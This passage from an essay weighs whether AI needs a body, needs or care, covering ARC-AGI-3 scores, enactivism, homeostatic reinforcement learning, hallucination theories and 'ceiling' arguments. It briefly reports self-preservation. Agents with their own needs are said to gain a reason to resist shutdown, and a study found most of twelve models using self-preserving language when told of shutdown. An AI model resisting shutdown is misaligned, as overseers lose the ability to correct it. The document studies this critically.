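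In a 2025 experiment, Yunfei Xie and colleagues trained a model by trial and error to play simple arcade games such as Snake. The model then did better on mathematics problems with diagrams, although the training contained no equations or worked solutions. One explanation is that steering a snake around a grid taught it something about space that geometry also requires. Another is that the games just gave it practice in reasoning step by step, as any puzzle with a clear result might.

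Researchers could tell these explanations apart with a version of Held and Hein's kitten experiment. They would train one model on games it played itself and a second on recordings of the same games, then test both on geometry. If the first model did better, choosing the moves would have mattered, but if the two did equally well, the benefit would have come from what was on the screen.

Acting can also help without any training. In 2022 Ruibo Liu and colleagues at Google asked language models questions about physics, such as which of two falling objects lands first, and had a program simulate each situation and pass the result to the model. Accuracy rose by about 28 percentage points when the models were given no worked examples and by 46 when they were given a few. The improvement came from access to the simulation results, not from a better understanding of physics.

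### Learning a game without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of computer games that test whether a player can learn by acting. The player needs no physical body, and no fast reflexes because nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. At each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, then presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. The designers excluded words, numbers and familiar pictures, so the games rely only on basic ideas such as objects persisting, colliding and falling.

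In one public game, ls20, the keys move a small block around a map with walls. A symbol in the corner of the screen differs from the symbol on a door, and the block can't pass through the door. When the player happens to move the block onto a certain tile, the corner symbol turns. After a few visits, the symbols match and the door opens. A bar also shrinks with every move, and the player discovers what it means when it runs out. Later levels combine these rules with new ones.

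The test counts how many actions a player needs. At launch, the score for a level was roughly

score = (actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²

with a limit on the credit for beating the person. If people need 20 actions and a model needs 40, the model gets 25% for a level it has solved. People can solve every game, but not every person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

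The best official scores rose very quickly in 2026:

| Date | Model | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

### Two scores for one model

The two September scores differ because of what Astra could remember. A language model usually writes out private reasoning before it acts. The standard setup discards that reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes the model chose to write down. OpenAI complained about this in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It also objected that the setup deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose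 from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now gives both kinds of score. ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it is the same for every company, and because it thinks a truly general system should be able to handle it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's setup with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than its score in the standard setup at maximum effort. TNW also admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups.

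The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, but 99.9% seems more relevant to whether a machine can learn from its own actions, because human players don't forget what they were thinking every time they press a key. In the setup behind the 99.9% figure, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. Strands Agents, which makes software for running models, has since claimed 99.95% for the older Claude Opus 5 with its own setup. The company is reporting on its own product, but the result fits the view that earlier models were held back largely by poor memory.

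Blind search can solve many levels of these games, but it can't explain Astra's result, because it needs a great many actions and Astra needed few. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe a program that mapped the states it had visited and systematically tried new actions, without learning anything. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in six early games, far more than the language models of the time.

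In its notes, Astra described each game in its own shorthand, recording where objects were and which control did what. In one game, it planned to extend one mechanism and then retract another in a single line that reads like algebra. When the researchers let it write code for a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote programs for finding routes, for combat and for the patrols' movements, and checked their predictions against what happened. This is close to the opposite of Brooks's method, because Astra used what it learned by acting to build the kind of central model that Herbert did without. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs such symbolic models, calls this vindicating. He doubts that it will carry over to open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize has a similar reservation, since its games have fixed rules and definite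 goals.

### Interaction without flesh

Defenders of embodiment have always stressed that a learner often has to act to find anything out, and ARC-AGI-3 supports them on this point. A player cannot work out what the tile does in ls20 just by looking at the first screen. Acting helps because it provides missing information, which doesn't require a body. A chemist who wants to know whether two liquids react has to mix them or get someone else to do it, and in the game a handful of keys is enough. So the results support a developmental claim about interaction, for rules that nobody has described, but count against the claim that the interaction must be bodily. Astra had a great deal of training before it played these games, so its results cannot show how a machine would learn if it had to begin with the keys alone.

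Acting through a robot requires additional information, such as where the hand is and how hard it is pressing. Brooks may be right that a robot will never handle things as well as people do without a rich sense of touch, but by touch he means data about forces, which a sheet of sensors could supply. Nothing in his argument implies that the sensors have to belong to something alive. His argument is also about a robot's hands. A lack of data about forces would not obviously hold back a machine doing physics or diplomacy, and if it did, the machine could be given hands with better sensors.

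None of the robots in these tests had flesh, pain or anything to lose, so the tests can't show what those would add. In a separate part of the Artificial Analysis test, the researchers gave the models a breakable dish and told them it was fragile. Seven of the nine broke it at least once. Poor control could explain this, since the models could barely grasp an ordinary dish either, and a person who cared very much about the dish would also drop it if she had so little control over her fingers. It is also possible, as a follower of Merleau-Ponty or Dreyfus might say, that "fragile" was only a word to the models because they had never had anything to lose by breaking a dish.

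## Machines with needs: whether things must matter to a mind

A torpedo that steers towards the noise of a ship can sense and move, and its movements change what it senses next. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993), who had studied with Heidegger, argued that it still has no purpose of its own, only the purpose of the people who fired it. Unlike a fox, which will starve if it keeps missing rabbits, a torpedo loses nothing when it misses.

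Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, used Jonas's idea to explain what they thought robots such as Brooks's still lacked. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Things are significant only to a being that has concerns of its own.
2. A being has concerns of its own only if it must keep acting in order to exist, and could fail.
3. A robot goes on existing whether it does anything or not.
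4. Therefore nothing is significant to a robot, whatever sensors and limbs it has.

Dreyfus extended this claim about meaning to performance. He concluded that such a machine has no basis for telling what is relevant and so cannot escape the frame problem.

Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that this premise is not logically necessary, and suggest judging it by how well the resulting theory holds together. Coherence is weak support, since a coherent theory can still be false.

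### From care to enactivism

"Care" was Heidegger's word for the way a person's own life matters to her. She finds herself in circumstances she did not choose, deals with whatever is at hand, and is always heading towards some future, knowing that her life will end. Her moods affect what she notices in a situation, so if smoke frightens her, she sees a staircase mainly as a way out. Heidegger was describing human beings, and thought that animals had at best an impoverished world. Jonas extended the idea to all living things, because every organism has to keep taking in and transforming matter to stay alive.

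Enactivists turned this into a theory of biology. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a system that produces its own parts. Its membrane holds in the chemicals whose reactions rebuild the membrane. A car's parts also serve the whole, but they don't make one another. Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson later developed its biological side. A standard example is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. The sugar would be the same molecule if there were no bacteria, but it is food only because of what a bacterium needs.

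In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out that self-production alone can't explain why a little sugar is better for a cell than none but worse than plenty, because a cell either keeps itself going or doesn't. He added a second requirement, adaptivity, which is the ability to detect that conditions are becoming dangerous and respond before they are fatal. Froese and Ziemke adopted both requirements for artificial agents.

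Dreyfus had demanded a model of a body very much like ours. Enactivism requires less in one respect, because a bacterium meets both requirements without hands or a brain, but more in another, because ordinary robots don't continually rebuild themselves. Froese and Ziemke wanted machines that would help explain living minds, and they accepted that an engineer might not care about this limitation.

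### An agent that gets thirsty

An obvious remedy is to give a robot needs. Domenico Parisi described a robot with two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. Froese and Ziemke replied that these inputs affect the robot's behaviour, but that only an observer regards them as hunger and thirst.

Other researchers have built needs into the reward from which an agent learns. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start with internal variables such as temperature and blood sugar, each with a set point, the level at which the body works best. "Drive" measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive. Suppose an agent has two variables, water and warmth, both with a set point of 10. One version of the formula is

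drive = √((10 − water)⁴ + (10 − warmth)⁴)

reward = drive before − drive after

The table shows what a drink that adds 2 units of water is worth to the agent in different conditions (the numbers are invented):

| Water before | Warmth | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 4 | 4 | 50.9 | 39.4 | 11.5 |

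A drink is worth a lot to a thirsty agent and little to one that is nearly satisfied, and it has negative value to one that has had enough. It is also worth less to a thirsty agent if that agent is freezing. Designers don't have to write a rule about when water matters, because its value follows from the agent's condition.

The agent must also prefer rewards that come sooner. If its water goes from 4 to 6 and then to 10, it earns 20 and then 16, or 36 in total. If its water first falls to 1 and then rises to 10, it earns −45 and then 81, which is also 36. An agent that weighted both steps equally would have no reason to avoid the second route, even though it would nearly die of thirst on the way. If it discounts the second reward to 90% of its value, the first route totals 34.4 and the second 27.9. Keramati and Gutkin proved in general that, for an agent that discounts future rewards, earning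 the most reward and staying closest to the set points require the same behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to act before a need arose, whereas a simple thermostat responds only once the room is cold. In an earlier experiment, researchers gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days. When the animals got the signal but no alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal, so they had evidently learned to warm up in advance. The simulated agents learned the same thing when they could choose between warming up and doing nothing.

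Researchers have since extended the approach. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses set points that move, as when an animal needs more water in reserve before a hot day. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies this kind of reward to eating over longer periods. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), agents learned to help a partner only when the partner's distress worsened their own condition, and not when they could merely observe the partner's internal state.

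The last result shows that information about a need doesn't motivate an agent unless the need affects its reward. But an engineer could get the same effect by adding the partner's welfare to the reward, without giving the agent any needs.

### Whether a simulated need is a need

In the thirst example, a programmer could rename "water" as "postage stamps" without changing the calculation. If the number falls to zero, no one dies, and the programmer can restart the program. An enactivist would conclude that the agent needs nothing.

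One can make the simulation more lifelike by making the agent vulnerable. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* defines vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to look after itself. A thirsty agent might move more slowly, for example, and so find it harder to reach water. This brings in some of the danger that Di Paolo thought essential, though only inside the simulation. A robot that has to find a charger before its battery runs out is a better candidate for having needs, because it really will stop if it fails. But it still exists when it stops, and someone can recharge it a year later. It would be much harder to deny that a robot had needs if its parts decayed unless it kept repairing them.

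The disagreement is partly about what a need is. The simulated agent has one if a need is whatever ranks an agent's options, changes with its condition and interrupts its other activities, but it probably doesn't if a need requires that something can actually go badly for the agent. Behavioural experiments can't decide between these definitions, because the agent would behave the same way under both.

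### A proposal for multimodal models

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, want to add something like needs to models that process images as well as text. One of the group, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, has long argued that feelings help people reason. The researchers distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is keeping track of one's own internal state. They think AI research has concentrated on external embodiment and neglected internal embodiment.

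They propose variables for internal energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect what the model finds rewarding, what it attends to, and which memories it stores and recalls. The model would also need feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones, so that it could predict and adjust its own state. If such a model controlled a household robot that was running low on energy, charging would become more valuable than tidying, the robot would attend more to sockets, and it might recall running out of power in a corridor.

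The paper suggests three kinds of test:

- An agent has to keep its energy and temperature stable, by resting or finding "food", even when this conflicts with its assigned task.
- Two or more agents affect one another's internal states, and testers see whether they share resources or respond to distress.
- A model has to monitor itself, which means more than keeping up a persona or criticising an answer it can read.

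The evidence for the proposal is indirect. People readily see a human figure in a dozen dots that mark the joints of a body, but Google's Gemini 2.0 called one such picture a constellation. Later versions recognised the figure, but every model the researchers tried failed when they rotated the picture by 20 degrees. Kadambi and colleagues suggest that people recognise the figure because they know their own bodies from inside. Studies of people born without arms give this little support. In Vannuscorps and Caramazza's 2016 experiments, such people recognised arm movements as well as other people did. In their 2023 study, people born without arms did worse with arm movements than with leg movements when they saw only points of light, but they recognised mimed hand actions as efficiently as others. Neither study suggests that a sense of hunger or body temperature would help. The newer Gemini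 models also improved without any internal states. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tried internal embodiment in these models, so their paper only gives a reason to run the experiment.

The journal *Neuron* published the work on 1 April 2026. McNulty (2026), in *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, an announcement from the University of Southern California, reports two further claims, that a model with internal embodiment would delay answering or look for more information when unsure, and that it would be safer because today's systems have "no built-in costs or disincentives". Training does penalise a model for bad answers by changing the connections that led to them, but a finished model usually faces no penalty for a mistake. Needs could also make a system less safe. An agent that learns to protect its own energy supply, even when this interferes with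 its task, has a reason to resist being switched off. Kadambi and colleagues hope that linking agents' states to people's would prevent such behaviour, but the evidence for this comes from small simulations.

### Do language models make things up because they don't care?

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently and confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that this happens because models lack what Heidegger called care, mood and temporality. In their main example, a user writes that Aristotle learned about the heavens from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may explain the influence at length, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born and the model often gives the right dates when asked. Ackermann and Emanuilov think a person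 rules the story out because she lives in time. For the model, they argue, words relate only to other words, and "Aristotle", "Galileo" and "astronomy" are closely associated.

Ackermann and Emanuilov predict that errors will cluster in questions that depend on matters such as time, mood and the practical use of things, and they call this prediction falsifiable. Their evidence includes seven answers from GPT-4. After reading that a flashlight was in the drawer and the batteries were on the shelf, GPT-4 put the flashlight on the shelf. In another answer, a man without an umbrella reached for sunscreen because the forecast was for heavy rain. In a third, less convincing example, a woman sits alone in the dark, listening to the rain, and wonders whether she has paid the gas bill. They count this as a failure of mood, but people do have practical thoughts at such moments. Seven chosen examples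 can't show that errors cluster in the kinds of questions they predict.

Ackermann and Emanuilov also told twelve models that they were about to be shut down. Ten of the twelve used more language about preserving themselves when a fictional record of reasoning came before the announcement. Reminding the models that they had no self or goals reduced such language in most cases. Ackermann and Emanuilov think the models are echoing how people talk about survival. This is plausible, but any theory that models continue a text to fit its context would predict the same result.

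The more ordinary explanations are that the training data contained too little about a subject, or that training rewarded guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues developed the second explanation in 2025. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right, and a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing earns 0.3 points on average, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, guessing earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model should answer "I don't know".

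The two accounts do seem to differ here. On the ordinary account, better scoring should reduce false statements even in a model that cares about nothing. A language model can defer or abstain, contrary to what Ackermann and Emanuilov write, because "I don't know" is also a string of words and training can make it more likely. They accept that the newest models are less likely to make the Aristotle mistake, but attribute this to added checks that hide the underlying defect. If every improvement counts as hiding the defect, improvement can't be evidence against their theory.

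A fair test of Ackermann and Emanuilov's prediction about clustering would compare questions about mood or time with questions about, say, chemistry, matched for difficulty and for how often the relevant facts appear in the training text. If the questions about mood or time still produced more errors, the difference would be hard to explain with the ordinary account. Ackermann and Emanuilov did not make this comparison.

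Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives a more cautious Heideggerian reading, arguing that a language model computes relevance without caring about it. He accepts that the engineering works and treats hallucination as a calibration fault that engineers can fix. He also writes that his account is not a causal alternative to statistical explanations of error. His reading therefore makes no rival prediction about when models will say false things.

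Shakeri makes one claim that sounds testable, that a system without care cannot ask whether it should be optimising at all. He fairly describes a hospital program that cuts costs by denying treatment to expensive patients. But a current chatbot will usually object if asked to design such a program, because it has learned from people who would object. Shakeri could reply that the objection is also a product of optimisation, but then his claim is no longer about what a machine will fail to do.

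### Consciousness, understanding and performance

Someone may use the argument from stakes to conclude that machines aren't conscious, that they don't understand, or that they can't outperform people. Each conclusion needs different support.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues only for the first. *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (Seth, 2026) starts from the idea that a brain's main job is to keep its body alive, which it does partly by predicting and controlling things like heart rate and blood oxygen. He thinks we experience this regulation as emotions and moods, which feel like things going well or badly. Regulation extends down to the chemistry by which each cell maintains itself, so he suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet, and in his view a simulated brain would be conscious only if consciousness were a kind of computation.

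Seth admits that he has no conclusive argument and that few share his view. Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* contrasts his view with that of Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google, who hold that life itself is computational. If they are right, being alive doesn't give an organism abilities that a computer couldn't have. Even if Seth is right, we can't conclude anything about how well a machine can perform, and he grants that today's systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways.

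Whether a machine without stakes understands depends on what "understanding" means. If it means finding something meaningful in one's own life, a being with no concerns cannot have it, and the constitutive claim is true in that sense. Understanding can also mean being able to explain something. An astronomer who explains why a star will explode has concerns of her own, but they are not part of the explanation, and someone else can check it without knowing her concerns.

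The best evidence that stakes improve performance comes from people with brain damage. Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who had frontal lobe tissue removed along with a tumour. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt very little and could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. Feelings seem to help people stop weighing options and choose. AlphaZero does this without any feelings about winning, by using a learned number that rates each position. Shakeri describes such numbers as performing the function of emotion without its substance. That may be a good reason to deny that the machine cares, but it also implies that the function can be performed without caring.

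An animal's needs still have an advantage over an engineer's objective, because they apply in situations that nobody foresaw. A fox doesn't need anyone to tell it that a fire matters. A robot whose only objective is to fold laundry might go on folding while the house floods. A language model can make up for some of this, because its training text describes what people do in floods, and it would probably advise the people in the house to leave.

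A machine's own needs would mostly help it notice what was relevant to itself. A nursing robot's need for electricity would help it notice power sockets, but not that a patient had stopped drinking. To notice that, it has to keep track of the patient's needs. Needs of its own would be most useful to a machine that had to keep itself running for years without human help, for example on another planet.

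## Arguments that a machine without a human body cannot surpass human minds

A machine might have no body, feelings or needs and still do better than people at almost everything. The ceiling claim denies this, but the usual arguments for it, if they succeed, support different conclusions. Some establish a ceiling on cognition as a whole. Others establish only a gap, where such machines would stay behind people in certain fields. Others establish a limit on speed, so a machine could still surpass people, but later than its makers hope.

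### Minds fitted to one body

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. He was answering the prediction that a machine slightly better than people at designing AI would redesign itself again and again until it left them far behind. Part of his argument concerns bodies:

1. Every intelligence we know is specialised in the problems of its own body and surroundings. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
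2. Intelligence can therefore grow only if mind, senses, limbs and surroundings develop together.
3. So nobody can make an agent arbitrarily intelligent by improving its brain alone.

Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain placed in the body of an octopus would survive more than a few days, because it comes prepared for grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.

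Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), went through the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the theorem but thought it irrelevant, because the real world is orderly and presents us with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. He used coin tosses to show how one method can be more general than another. A program that always expects heads 73% of the time does well with one kind of coin. Laplace's rule of succession does well with any biased coin, because it learns from the tosses:

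chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

If a coin has come up heads 7 times in 100 tosses, Laplace's rule gives the chance of heads on the next toss as 8/102, or about 8%, while the first program still gives 73%. A person is more general still. If the tosses repeat the pattern heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule ends up giving heads a one-third chance each time, but a person soon predicts every toss. None of the three can handle every possible sequence, but each handles more than the one before. So one mind can be generally better than another even though no mind is completely general.

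Yudkowsky added that people can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. The example is less clear than he suggests, because astronauts took air and warmth with them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that nearly all our plans would quickly fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. The astronauts also relied on thousands of engineers, which fits another of Chollet's claims, that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, tools and other people. But a machine can use these too, so the claim gives no reason to think that benefiting from them requires a human body.

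Yudkowsky expected that people could learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, as they learn to fly aeroplanes. He accepted that any mind needs some experience of a new body, but Chollet had not shown that it needs a lot, or that getting it takes decades rather than days. Even if it needs a lot, simulation may provide it, as it provided the thousands of years of practice for the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube.

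Chollet also argued that if brains were what limited us, people with very high IQs would solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replied that human brains are all nearly the same, so we can learn little from the best of them about what a very different mind could do. He compared this to a chimpanzee concluding from the cleverest chimpanzee that nobody could ever build a rocket. He also mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and became better than any human player.

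This is a good answer to the argument from exceptional people, but it is less convincing when Yudkowsky asks why a more general program shouldn't overtake human science in the same way. A Go program can play a whole game inside a computer in seconds because it has the rules, whereas somebody has to test a new drug to find out how it affects the liver, because nobody has rules that would predict this.

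Chollet later designed the original ARC test, in 2019, and co-founded the ARC Prize. GPT-6 Astra's success on the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, counts against his 2017 argument, because Astra has no body and learned mostly from records of human life.

### Reason without emotion

Mitchell (2021) is more cautious than Chollet. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, she lists "intelligence is all in the brain" as one of four fallacies that make researchers overconfident. She argues that human intelligence seems to be a closely connected system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and she finds nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that "pure rationality" could exist apart from these. She therefore doubts that there could be a machine like the one Bostrom imagined, which is brilliant at making paperclips and uses up the Earth's resources to make more.

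This evidence comes from people, though, and abilities that occur together in people may occur separately in other systems. Bakshi (2026) notes in *What General Intelligence Requires* that human intelligence is the only general intelligence we can study, which makes it hard to tell which of its features any general intelligence must have. Machines already have some of the abilities Mitchell describes without the traits she connects them to in people. Chess programs evaluate positions without emotion, and language models have acquired much of the common sense that she thought machines lacked, apparently without desires.

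The paperclip example also combines two defects, a lack of common sense and a lack of concern for people. Mitchell is right that a machine would be a strange sort of genius if it didn't know people would object to its plan. But a machine could know this and carry on anyway because it didn't care about them, which is different from lacking intelligence.

*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) summarizes one of Mitchell's talks and gives a milder version of her view, that intelligence is hard to understand without considering the brain as part of a body in particular surroundings. Someone could accept this as advice about studying people and still try to build a mind in another way. Mitchell lists as an open question how far intelligence, emotion and embodiment can be separated, so her paper challenges confident predictions of superintelligence but does not establish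 a limit on machine intelligence.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

*Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) defends Dreyfus's view that people learn much of what they know by growing up in a culture and acting in it. Fjelland argues that computers do neither, that they are "not in the world", and that they will therefore never have an intelligence like ours.

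One of his examples of tacit knowledge, taken from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, is riding a bicycle. A rider who begins to fall to the left steers left, and stays upright by riding in a series of slight curves. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so a rider going twice as fast needs a curve only a quarter as sharp. Cyclists don't know this rule, and it wouldn't help them if they did. But it might well help an engineer programming a robot to ride, so knowledge can be tacit in people without being beyond a machine.

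Fjelland grants that neural networks can acquire a kind of tacit knowledge, since AlphaGo learned to recognise what Go experts can describe only as "good shape". But he thinks this works only in an idealised world such as a board game, and that computers will fail in the human world. He gives two examples, which have since been tested on later machines.

Fjelland argues that computers can't answer causal questions because they can't intervene, for example by removing a suspected cause to see whether the effect stops. His example is John Snow, a London doctor who investigated cholera in the 1850s. Among households whose water came from a polluted part of the Thames, 315 in every 10,000 had a death, compared with 37 for another company's customers. Snow sealed a pump he suspected, and the epidemic ended. However, most people who know that dirty water spreads cholera learned it by reading rather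 than by intervening. Fjelland also says that doctors could not wait decades for an experiment on smoking, and had to infer from the records of people who already smoked that it causes cancer.

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs such as altitude and temperature and asked which affects the other. It was right 97% of the time, though it may have been reproducing answers from its training text. In the same year Zhijing Jin and colleagues found that language models did little better than chance at working out causes from a list of correlations alone. These results suggest that the models of 2023 could state many causal facts but were poor at discovering new ones. Since then, machines have begun to intervene for themselves. Astra, for example, learned what each key did in ARC-AGI-3 by pressing it.

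Fjelland's other example is conversation. He asked Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several competitions, whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered but called the question dumb, and when he asked it to explain why, it wrote "Why do I exist?" Fjelland says any child could have done better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that they had told to play a particular character. The judges took the model for the person 73% of the time. A longer conversation might have exposed it. But Fjelland had expected computers to fail such tests because they have no understanding, and he did not suggest that they would pass short ones.

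He also retells a story by the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist who works in the concentration camp at Buchenwald. His patients have terrible nightmares, and some are sure that people are watching them and will hurt them. They all get worse, however hard he tries. Fjelland concludes that we need to know the patients' situation, not their brain chemistry, to understand them, and he is surely right. But a language model could explain why the patients were afraid if it were given one sentence describing their situation. It would not know what being a prisoner was like, but Fjelland admits that few of us do, and that we understand such people only to some degree. He gives no reason why a machine's degree of understanding must be too low to be useful.

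Law may supply a better example of knowledge that text leaves out. A contributor to a 2026 discussion among philosophers, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, writes that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The models learn from written judgments, and judges don't write down everything that influences their decisions. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran found something similar in 2025 when they gave GPT-4o an invented appeal that other researchers had already given to American federal judges. The judges had responded to how sympathetic the defendant was and paid little attention to precedent, while the model did the reverse.

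A lawyer who used the model to predict a judge's rulings would therefore get poor advice. This does not necessarily make the model a worse judge, since many people think judges ought to follow precedent. The gap may also be due to limited training data. Courts record how judges voted as well as what they wrote, and a model trained on both might learn what influences judges beyond the reasons they write down. So the example is evidence of a gap in one field, but there is no sign yet that the gap is permanent.

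### The argument from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim much more. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that no machine could equal or exceed human intelligence, for mathematical reasons:

1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, namely the whole human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
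2. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
3. A computer can do only what some mathematical model specifies.
4. Therefore no computer can have human intelligence or anything greater.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, support the claim about models with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all the cases together. They illustrate the opposite with a bet described by Ole Peters. In each round, your money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But someone who wins and loses equally often ends every two rounds with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times what they had. After ten wins and ten losses, £100 has become

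100 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ £35

while the expected average for the crowd is

100 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ £265

A few very lucky gamblers account for most of that average, and it tells a typical gambler nothing about what to expect.

Machine learning relies on later situations being like those in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones, so a low error in training guarantees nothing about the future. That is correct, but it doesn't show that a machine must fail. People also have to use the past to deal with the future, with no guarantee of success. When someone offers a proof that superhuman machines are impossible, Yudkowsky recommends asking why it doesn't also rule out humans. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that people don't run on models, since they are complex systems themselves. They would then have to identify something an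 organism does in a new situation that no computation could do equally well, and their mathematics of non-ergodic systems doesn't show what that is.

An even larger gap in the argument is that a machine need not copy human intelligence to surpass it. If the premises are true, they show that no computer will reproduce everything a human mind does, but a computer that falls short of that could still do better physics than humans. Engineers built aeroplanes that outfly pigeons without an adequate model of a pigeon, and AlphaZero beats grandmasters without a model of a grandmaster.

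Some critics reply to Landgrebe and Smith that the brain is a physical system and that a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith fairly answer that this principle is a conjecture and that applying it would require knowing the state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path through a non-ergodic world and would not help predict that world. This last point weakens their case, because a living physicist also follows only one path, and an exact simulation of her would be as good at physics as she is.

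Landgrebe and Smith's earlier predictions look weaker now than when they made them. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they wrote that models produced by machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue". University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the* (2022) reported their view that nobody could engineer a machine to rival a crow. ChatGPT appeared later that year, and hundreds of millions of people now hold conversations with chatbots. The 2019 paper's thesis was that no machine could master dialogue "in its full generality". Every chatbot sometimes goes wrong, so the thesis can still be defended, but it is hard to say what a machine would have to do to refute it.

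In the 2026 paper they reply that the tests are unreliable. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that several models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The audit doesn't simply count against the machines, because tests that reject correct solutions can understate a model's ability even if memorised answers overstate it.

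Memorised answers also cannot explain how a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before. Landgrebe and Smith could accept such results, because they distinguish complex systems from "logic systems", whose behaviour equations can capture. They could say that machines will excel at mathematics but remain poor at politics, friendship and other open-ended matters. This would be more plausible than their present conclusion, but it would mean that machines fall short of humans only in some fields.

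### Experiments take time

In 2008 the technology writer Kevin Kelly used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He argued that nobody will find out how the body ages just by reading every paper on the subject and thinking hard, because somebody has to do experiments, and cells age at their own pace. Likewise, he argued, physicists a thousand times cleverer than ours would still need a particle collider.

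In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked how much people would gain from more intelligence if nothing else changed, much as economists ask how much more a farm would produce with more land alone. He listed things that would hold research back however clever the researcher was, including the speed of physical processes, missing data, unpredictable systems, and human laws and habits. He still expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

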